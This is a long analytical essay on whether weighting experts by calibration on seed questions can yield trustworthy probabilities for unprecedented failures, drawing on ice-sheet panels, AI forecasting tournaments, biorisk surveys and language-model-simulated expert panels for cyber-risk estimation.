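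*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* criticises this use of expert judgment. The paper accepts that expert probabilities can be valuable when analysts can calibrate them against known data, but argues that such calibration is difficult for phenomena that nobody has observed and that arise from poorly understood processes. It also cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that what the experts know is compatible with too many probability distributions. *Evolving understanding of Antarctic ice-sheet physics and ambiguity in probabilistic sea-level projections* (2017) likewise concludes that it is currently impossible to identify a single correct distribution for the ice sheets' response.

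In their exchange with de Vries and van de Wal, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke had already given the general answer that it may be impossible to check the models against measurements, "but we can validate the experts who assess the uncertainties". They compared this with climate modelling, where researchers give less weight to, or exclude, models that reproduce past Arctic temperatures badly.

The reply is right about one kind of skill. An expert who gives narrow, wrong ranges for Icelandic ice caps will probably do the same for Antarctica, so the panel is better off giving that expert less weight. But the true answers to the seed questions would have been the same whether or not tall ice cliffs collapse in a warmer world. The scores therefore show which experts usually leave enough room for error about ice as it behaves now, but not whether an expert who fears such a collapse is wiser than one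 who dismisses it.

A high scorer can also go wrong by misunderstanding the question, as happened in the 2018 study. The questionnaire asked about discharge. When ice rests on a bed below sea level, the total flow into the ocean is larger than its effect on sea level, because some of the ice only replaces water it had displaced. Eighteen of the 22 experts gave the effect on sea level. The other four gave the total flow, including one with a high calibration score and a large weight. The team noticed in time and corrected the answers using output from an ice-sheet model. No seed question could have revealed the mistake, because the misunderstanding was about the target question itself.

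The two workshops produced similar answers. For 5°C of warming, excluding the 8 centimetres of existing trend, the performance-weighted medians were 44 centimetres in Washington and 42 near London, and the 95th percentiles were 166 and 198. Bamber and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness. The agreement is reassuring about the procedure, but both groups had read the same papers and knew the same models, so they could easily share an error.

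### The IPCC and the ice cliffs

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment (2021) used the elicited results but kept them out of its main projections. Under very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for the total rise in sea level by 2100, which includes the expansion of warming water and the melting of smaller glaciers. It also gave a second range, labelled "low confidence", which added the 2019 panel's distributions and results from a newer version of DeConto's model. This range took the outer limits of the different methods instead of averaging them. Its top was 1.60 metres, and the assessment told governments that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

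This treatment avoids the question of how far to trust the panel, but it leaves a planner with two ranges and no probability that the second is the one to use. That missing probability is Ord and colleagues' P(not A), the chance that the main argument is unsound.

Research since 2016 has weakened the case for runaway cliff collapse this century. DeConto and colleagues (2021) reduced their central estimate for Antarctica under very high emissions to about a third of a metre. Morlighem and colleagues (2024) simulated Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable in West Antarctica, in three models. Removing its floating shelf did not cause runaway retreat this century. When they forced the glacier back to a position with a taller cliff, the ice thinned and sped up, which slowed the collapse. This study covered only one glacier, and its models could be missing something else.

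Cliff collapse now looks less threatening, but that doesn't show that the panel's upper tail was too high. In *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (2022), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues report that the dominant uncertainty about the flow of Antarctic ice this century was how much the floating shelves hold it back. A shelf can weaken and let ice flow faster without any cliff collapsing, so an expert could reject the cliff hypothesis and still have good reason for a long upper tail. The quantiles don't record how much of the tail came from each process, so nobody can subtract the cliffs' share.

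### The probability of a big surprise

Leonard Smith and Erica Thompson study how people use mathematical models in decisions. With co-authors, they have proposed that anyone who publishes probabilities from a model should also publish the probability of a "big surprise", an outcome that makes the model's probabilities uninformative. A user who sees a 1% chance of flooding next to a 20% chance of a big surprise knows not to rely on the 1% figure when deciding what to build.

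Under the proposal, experts would state directly what could only be inferred from the calculation with q. Their answers would also separate two reasons for uncertainty that a single distribution combines. One expert may give a wide range because the model's parameters are uncertain, and another because the model itself may be wrong. The two can give identical quantiles, but only the second expert's reason is grounds for doubting a proof that relies on the model.

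Neither ice-sheet panel had to give this probability, and no published panel seems to have supplied one for any model through structured elicitation. The 2018 questionnaire came close. Experts were asked whether any scenarios above their 95% values deserved attention and, if so, which, but not how likely those scenarios were. The format had already fixed the total probability above the 95% value at 5%, so an expert who feared a catastrophe with a 2% chance could leave all three quantiles unchanged.

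The IPCC's Fifth Assessment is one informal precedent. It gave ranges of sea-level rise that contained 90% of the model-based distribution but described them as only "likely", which allowed up to a 34% chance of an outcome outside the range instead of 10%. By the same formula as before, a 34% chance would imply a q of at least 27%. The IPCC reached this judgment by discussion, without seed questions or published individual answers.

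An analyst could ask a panel tomorrow for the probability that a model is wrong, but scoring the panel's members would be much harder. That would take seed questions, which have known answers, about whether earlier models had missed a big surprise. Each model gives only one such answer, often decades late. The 2007 projections that omitted fast ice flow extend to 2100, so most of a century remains before they can be fully checked.

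## AI forecasters whose short-run predictions have been checked

Forecasts about AI can be checked much sooner than forecasts about ice sheets. A question about next year's best score on a mathematics test can be answered next year, and researchers have already scored more than 150 people on questions like this. An analyst who wanted a panel to estimate ε for an AI system would therefore have plenty of seed questions. It is harder to know whether someone's good score on them is a reason to trust the probability they give for an AI failure that has never happened.

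### What might carry over

People who trust high scorers on an event without precedent assume that these forecasters have a better sense than others of how much they don't know, even if they know no more about the event. They also assume that this sense is partly a stable trait that forecasters bring to any question. The best evidence for such a trait comes from the Good Judgment Project, which scored thousands of volunteers on their forecasts of world events and named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of them kept that status the following year, compared with the 2% or so expected if the ranking had been luck.

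In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, psychometric tests helped predict who would forecast well when there was little past performance to go on, and past performance became the better predictor as it accumulated. Both results held on data the researchers had not used to fit their predictions. Atanasov (2023) reviews many such measures, including "intersubjective" ones, which score people by comparing their forecasts with other people's. These don't require known answers, so an analyst could use them to score people forecasting an unprecedented failure. But if the whole panel is wrong, a measure that rewards agreement with the panel will favour less accurate forecasters.

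Skill at answering seed questions may not transfer to estimating the chance of a world-model error, because seed questions reward knowledge of regular processes. To forecast a benchmark score, a forecaster needs to know how fast scores have been rising and how much they vary. To estimate the chance of a world-model error, the forecaster has to judge whether the engineers have left something out, and a new kind of failure depends on what nobody has listed. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) similarly argues that forecasting tournaments ask clear-cut questions, unlike the messy problems people face outside them.

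Both arguments could be right, because they are about different abilities. An expert who gives suitably wide ranges for benchmark scores may also be slow to believe that a list of hazards is complete. That caution would be a reason to raise an ε of one in a million, but it wouldn't help the expert choose between one in 10,000 and one in ten.

Tournament scores also barely reflect differences between very small probabilities. Most tournaments use the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). When an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance gets a penalty of almost zero. The gap between the combined forecasts of superforecasters and regular forecasters, 0.146 against 0.195, is hundreds of times larger.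 A forecaster could therefore be wrong about every one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 and still become a superforecaster.

Nobody has a record of long-range forecasts good enough to show how reliable long-range forecasters are. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for past studies of such forecasts and then commissioned a new one, but both the past studies and the new one were difficult to learn from. The remaining option is to score people on short-run questions and see how those scores relate to their long-run views.

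### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some for the next few years and some for as far ahead as 2100. They worked alone at first, then in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers rewarded them for being accurate and for persuading others. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results as its "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe.

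The specialists thought the long-run dangers, especially those from AI, were greater than the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. A reader deciding which group to believe would naturally check which had been right about other things.

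By mid-2025 the Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The two groups did about equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

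Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
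| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes in the table between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, an analyst could multiply these ratios to get a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If that was the only thing either group misjudged, the four outcomes together provide little more evidence than one of them, which would favour the experts by a factor of between two and four.

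Climate technology advanced more slowly than both groups forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. An analyst would therefore have given the experts more weight using seed questions only about AI than using seed questions only about climate technology.

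The comparison with simple rules supports the argument against transfer. Individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. A forecaster could therefore score well by assuming that the near future would resemble the recent past, which is the wrong assumption to make about a new kind of failure.

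### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

How much weight this result can bear depends partly on its statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a relation of a given size if there is one. With at most 169 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.15 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The participants' scores also contain luck, which weakens any correlation with them. If luck accounts for half of the variance in the scores, the observed correlation will on average be about 71% (the square root of one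 half) of the real one. The power is then as follows:

| Real correlation | Power if scores contain no luck | Power if half the variance is luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 79% |

The tournament could therefore have detected a moderate relation but would probably have missed a weak one. The right-hand column seems more realistic, because there were only 38 questions and several shared a cause. Among the superforecasters alone, a correlation of 0.3 would have gone undetected about a quarter of the time, even if luck had not affected their scores.

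Even a weak correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of a risk can matter to a regulator. If one standard deviation in those estimates is a factor of ten, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that the typical estimates of the most accurate and least accurate quarters of participants differ by a factor of 2.4.

The larger problem is that the correlation between accuracy and the estimates doesn't measure whether skill transfers, and more participants would not fix that. If the true risk were 1%, accurate forecasters all said about 1%, and inaccurate ones said 0.1% or 10% in equal numbers, skill would transfer perfectly. The correlation would still be zero, because the errors fall on both sides. Closer agreement among the most accurate participants than among the rest would be a better sign of transfer, but still weak evidence, since people who think alike can agree on a wrong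 answer. A strong correlation would also have been ambiguous, because it would not have shown that the accurate forecasters were right about 2100.

So the dispute between specialists and superforecasters can't be settled by asking which long-run view the most accurate people hold, because they don't consistently hold either. The result does not refute transfer, however. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

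### Epidemics made easier by AI

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a later study, covers a danger much closer to the one a safety case has to consider. Its participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that language models had acquired several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI developers adopted safeguards and governments made screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders mandatory.

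Over ten years these figures amount to risks of about 3%, 14% and 4%. Scoring them would take too long to be useful. If the true annual risk were either 0.3% or 1.5%, it would take nearly 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower figure by twenty to one.

The respondents had also forecast when language models would match the virologists on the test, and the median forecast was after 2030. When the researchers gave the test to virologists and compared the results, they found that models had already passed that threshold.

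Someone who accepted both of the panel's median forecasts would have planned for a risk near 0.3% until after 2030, even though one of the conditions for the 1.5% estimate had already been met. The risk was not necessarily 1.5%, because the experts had assumed several capabilities and the researchers checked only this one. But an error about timing alone could have made the planner's figure up to five times too low, even if the experts understood epidemics correctly.

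An analyst could use the timing question as a seed and give more weight to respondents who expected the capability early. This probably wouldn't improve the 1.5% estimate. Guessing when a model will pass a test takes knowledge of AI, while the conditional risk depends on who might want to start an epidemic and what stops them now. A biologist who badly misjudged the timing could still be the best person to ask about the risk.

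### The 2026 panel

The Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Choosing whom to trust could therefore make a large difference. An analyst who relied on one typical expert instead of averaging everyone's distributions would lose about half of the variance, and would need a good reason to do so.

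In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher and the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

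That may be true, but this question is weaker evidence for it than the percentages suggest. A reader commented beneath the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so the median forecast of 14% meant about two problems. The four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best result from any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

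The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

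The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach 8 hours on METR's 80% horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would be around 11 hours by the end of the year. The two medians may still be right, but only if progress slows sharply.

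### An error that everyone makes

Performance weighting can do little to correct a panel whose experts err in the same direction. Let F(e, x) be the probability that expert e gives to an answer of x or lower. The combined probability is a weighted average, Σ w(e) F(e, x), with weights that sum to one. If x is at or above every expert's 95% quantile, each F(e, x) is at least 0.95, and so is their weighted average. The combined 95% quantile therefore can't exceed the highest individual one. If the true answer is above every expert's 95% quantile, it is also above the combined one, whatever the weights.

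Scores can make such a panel look better than it is. Suppose two experts, Cara and Dan, each forecast ten AI benchmarks, and every result is higher than both of their medians. Three results exceed Cara's 95% quantile and seven exceed Dan's. Her calibration score is 0.0007 and his is 0.00000015. If their information scores are equal, she gets about 4,700 times his weight, so the combined forecast is almost entirely hers. Its median is still too low every time, and three of the ten results exceed its 95% quantile. The weights show only that Cara is better than Dan. The client has to look at her calibration score itself to see that neither is good enough, as with the four soil experts in the nuclear study.

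An analyst who notices the pattern could correct the answers instead of reweighting them. The result on LiveCodeBench Pro was about 2.4 times the median forecast, so the analyst might multiply the panel's future forecasts by 2.4. But a correction, like an expert's skill, may not transfer to other questions. The tournament participants' forecasts were too low for AI and too high for climate technology, so a correction learned from the AI forecasts would have made the climate ones worse. For ε, even the direction of the correction is unclear. If AI improves faster than experts expect, a system may find actions that the builders of a world model never considered, but the builders may also have better tools for finding what they left out.

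The tournament and panel figures are mostly group medians, and some individuals were surely closer to the truth. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the top quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. The Institute plans to identify the people who did best on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. Performance weighting could help here, since it can identify a member who was right when the majority was wrong.

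Scoring forecasters on short-run AI predictions could also reward a habit of always expecting rapid change. When every surprise is that progress was faster than expected, people with this habit will score best, whether they understand AI or are simply enthusiastic about technology. Seed questions from a field where progress has disappointed, such as carbon capture, would help to tell these people apart, but AI experts would then be answering questions outside their field.

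### How quickly the seeds age

Ice and plumes of radioactive material behave much as they did ten years ago, so an expert's score from an old panel is still evidence of how well they understand them. In AI, the systems that experts were scored on may since have been replaced. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, it grows about sevenfold in a year. An expert who does well on seed questions from last autumn has shown an understanding of systems that could only handle much shorter tasks and may have failed in different ways.

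Forecasters' views also change over time. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Institute twice asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of historical impact. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. In the late 2025 survey, experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed, but by spring the superforecasters expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did. Giving superforecasters low weights because of their 2.3% forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad would penalise a group that has since revised its views more than the experts have.

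The measurements used to check forecasts can also be revised. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) described a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is more than the gap between the May result and the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. In June, METR published figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but said they were not robust. Respondents who completed the spring survey in its last three days could also have looked up the Mythos result before answering, so an analyst using that question as a seed would have to exclude their answers.

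Using only recent seeds creates the problem that Calleo identified, because most benchmark results in any three-month period depend on the same few new models. Twenty questions about those models might be worth only a handful of independent ones, since a single strong release would push nearly all the answers up together. Spreading the seeds over several years makes them more independent, but the older ones then describe systems that nobody uses any more. A panel on AI therefore has to trade relevance against independence, unlike a panel on ice, which can have many seeds that are both relevant and reasonably independent.

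## AI risk models that rely on elicited probabilities

Analysts can avoid this trade by asking no seed questions. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, asked none when it built a series of models that estimate how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks. The models cover misuse by attackers ranging from amateur hackers to government agencies, and none of their probabilities is the probability of a world-model error. But SaferAI, like anyone estimating ε, had to supply numbers that no data can provide, so what it used in place of seed questions is relevant here.

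### From a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the procedure. The analysts choose a scenario, such as a criminal group that locks a small company's files and demands a ransom, and split the risk into factors:

expected yearly damage = number of groups × attacks per group × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack.

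The analysts then split the attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between its computers. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they estimate its chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the previous step having succeeded.

The analysts next set a baseline, the value of each factor when attackers have no useful AI. They take it from crime statistics and incident reports, and a specialist reviews it. As a check, they once sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This check is the closest the method comes to a seed question. It shows that one expert could recognise wrong figures, which is easier than supplying right ones.

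To estimate the effect of AI, the analysts use a benchmark whose tasks they can rank by difficulty. They ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a language model can solve more than nine times in ten, and to estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that model. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so that the analysts can later use a new model's benchmark score to look up its risk.

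For each estimate, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. The analysts then run a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random and uses that person's answers for every factor. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so all have equal weight. The experts do "simple calibration exercises" beforehand, but the results don't affect anyone's weight.

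The method also leaves out the remainder r, the probability that something unlisted happens. Murray and colleagues explain that analysts would normally add a "leak" term for routes to success that the model omits, but they set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also warn that if tests understate what an AI system can do, all the estimates that depend on its score will be too low at once.

### Two groups that each agreed

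SaferAI first piloted the question on a single step, in which a crime group creates malware to attack a large company. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this pilot, which gave experts a baseline of 25% and five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts had 15 minutes per task to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it and revise.

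Of the 20 people invited, nine attended and two of them left after an hour. The analysts discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question. The remaining experts, in two separate groups, gave these final probabilities that the malware step would succeed:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
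| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable (2 hours) | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours) | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF (5½ hours) | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, the average estimate is 58%, 12 points from the nearest expert's. Estimates within each group ended up close together, but the two groups were 34 points apart. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied, in effect, that puzzles are neat and isolated, unlike real malware work. If SaferAI had convened only one of the groups, it would have seen near-perfect agreement and missed the dispute.

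Seed questions about puzzles would not have settled the groups' disagreement either, because it was about what success on puzzles means outside them. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The results would also make good seed questions for a later panel.

### Nine scenarios and one human panel

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because ten factors at five levels of difficulty meant 50 estimates per person in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and a human specialist checked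 the results for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Two experts gave answers that looked like mistakes. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of the baseline without AI, perhaps after overlooking the baseline. The other gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of difficulty. Either answer could have been deliberate, and someone who shared Group B's view of puzzles might well give the same estimate at every level. Seed scores would have provided some evidence of how carefully these two experts usually answered. Equal weighting gives each of them a ninth of the weight regardless of how careful they were.

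Both kinds of panel assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but some of their quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound because the analyst multiplies the factors, so if three quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

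In two of the other scenarios, the simulated answers implied that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts expected current tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same, so a narrower range can look like a safety improvement. The same would happen to ε, which is also a mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

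### Coherence with the consensus

Without seed questions, the analysts needed another sign of which experts understood their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should presumably be less certain and give a wider range. For each expert, the analysts calculated the Spearman correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average, which they call "coherence to consensus". The correlation is high when both measures rank the questions in a similar order. The nine experts' scores varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

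Murray and colleagues point out that this score doesn't measure accuracy, because every expert might be far from the truth. It also can't reveal general overconfidence, because it depends only on order. Suppose an expert's best guesses on three questions are 1, 2 and 3 points from the group's average, and the ranges are 4, 8 and 12 points wide. The score is a perfect 1. If every range were a tenth as wide, none would reach the group's average, but the score would still be 1.

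Coherence to consensus also penalises an expert who correctly and confidently disagrees with the group. In the nuclear panel on dry deposition, for example, the seed questions gave all the weight to the one expert who avoided the others' apparent error. That expert would have scored low on coherence to consensus if they had given narrow ranges where they were far from the others.

The methodology paper similarly notes that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before uplift studies begin and then compare them with the results. Until they do, nobody knows whether any of these experts would pass a calibration test. In the meantime, the analyst could use ordinary seed questions, such as how many ransomware attacks a security company will record next quarter. But sources report widely different values for the same cybercrime statistic, so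 the analyst would have to choose questions whose answers are not in dispute.

### Language models as the whole panel

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, went further and replaced all the human experts with one language model. In Delphi, the older procedure that SaferAI's protocol adapts, experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of the others' reasoning and revise. Here the model plays five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and also writes the summary. The panel's answer is an unweighted average or a median, or in one case an equal-weighted combination of distributions.

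Lorenz and Fritz accept that nobody can check such a panel's answers to the real questions. They propose two tests that any reliable panel must pass and treat agreement with human panels as supporting evidence.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on predictions that could be checked. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' scores and descriptions of the systems, and asked for the missing score. They did this on three benchmarks with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory does not seem to explain the result, because the errors were about three to four times as large when the models were asked to recall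 Cybench scores without any context.

The second test is whether the estimates respond to evidence. When the panel saw only anonymous numbers, the correlation within a given type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. Naming the AI systems restored most of the correlation, while describing the benchmark made little difference. The estimates therefore depend on relevant information, but the test can't show whether they change by the right amount.

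A rerun of the 2019 ice-sheet study illustrates this. Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 recent measurements in which each ice sheet had added only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres more to sea level than its earlier trend implied, a difference smaller than the margins of error. The panel's median for the year 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A few years without much acceleration give some reason to expect less sea-level rise, but nobody can say whether they justify lowering a three-century projection by 20%. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right.

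The third comparison, with human panels, gave mixed results. On the malware pilot, GPT-5.1 was on average 5 points from Group A, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. But SaferAI's own simulated experts had resembled the more cautious humans and doubted that puzzle-solving reveals much about real attacks. The two sets of simulated experts thus took opposite sides of the dispute, and each resembled some of the human experts.

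On ransomware, the panels gave these medians for a model that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attacks per group per year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Switching the language model that simulates the experts from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 would multiply the estimated number of attacks by nearly 19. The choice of expert personas mattered much less. After discussion, two personas on the same language model differed by only 0.5 points per task, compared with 4.4 for the same persona on different models, so using five personas on one model is closer to consulting one expert than five.

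### What a high correlation shows

Much of the panels' 0.97 correlation on BountyBench, one of the three benchmarks, was easy to achieve because scores differed so much between types of task. The AI systems detected at most 12.5% of the vulnerabilities but patched up to 90%. A forecaster who gave every system the average for its type of task would have a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

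Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions that were all exactly half the true score would have a correlation of 1. The small average errors rule this out for the benchmarks. But an error of five percentage points is tolerable only for answers in the tens of per cent, and it would be much larger than any ε that a safety proof could use. On CyberGym, the third benchmark, the panel made its largest errors when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel could see. People who estimate the risk from future AI always have to extrapolate in this way.

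The panelists were also weak at estimating uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. An expert who offered them as 90% ranges would score badly under the classical model. Lorenz and Fritz call the panels "calibrated" only in the sense that the average predicted success rates were close to the actual ones.

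The main limitation is that benchmark scores are the wrong kind of seed for the disputed question about malware, because its answer depends on how criminals, companies and police behave. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot could have predicted every Cybench score equally well and still disagreed by 34 points on that question.

### When discussion removes the right answer

Another episode shows how seeking consensus can make a panel worse. The ransomware questionnaire listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who paid and a 30% chance that a victim would pay. It then asked for the average ransom, which the human experts took to mean the average among victims who paid. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas instead multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000.

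One Opus persona read the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the easiest task. After reading in the summary that one expert was well above the rest, it cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and should moderate. After the discussion, the panel's estimates were closer together but further from the answer to the intended question.

Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and traced the problem to an ambiguous sentence in the question. After they reworded it and ran the panel again, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Reconvening nine human experts would have taken far longer, and the ambiguity might never have been noticed.

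### A world model with thousands of assumptions

No human panel could assess thousands of assumptions one by one. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study using language models, at a cost of about $1 per factor with GPT-5.1 and $8 with Opus 4.1. Each factor covered five levels of AI capability. At those prices, assessing 5,000 assumptions would cost between $5,500 and $38,000.

Eliciting probabilities from language models could help decide where human experts should look first, since that requires only a rough ranking. Engineers could repeat the elicitation whenever they change the world model, and could use several unrelated language models to see where the answers differ. They could also use it to find badly worded questions before a human panel meets.

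Because language models are cheap to query, each model on a panel could also answer the 3,000 or so seed questions needed to check a 99.9% quantile, and analysts could then weight the models by their performance. Someone would still have to find that many independent questions with known answers that were not in the models' training data.

The panel's estimates would still not establish the total probability of error. An analyst who doesn't know how the assumptions depend on one another can add up their probabilities of failure to get an upper bound on the probability that at least one fails. With 5,000 assumptions, keeping that bound below 1% requires an average probability below two in a million. If the panel gave each assumption a one in a thousand chance of failing, the sum would be 5, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

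The panel would also assess only the assumptions that someone had written down. SaferAI's falsified baseline suggests a way to test for omissions. Engineers could delete known hazards from a list and count how many the panel restores. If it restored all of 300 independently chosen deletions, they could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of hazards like those. But these would all be hazards that somebody had already thought of, which are probably the easiest to find.

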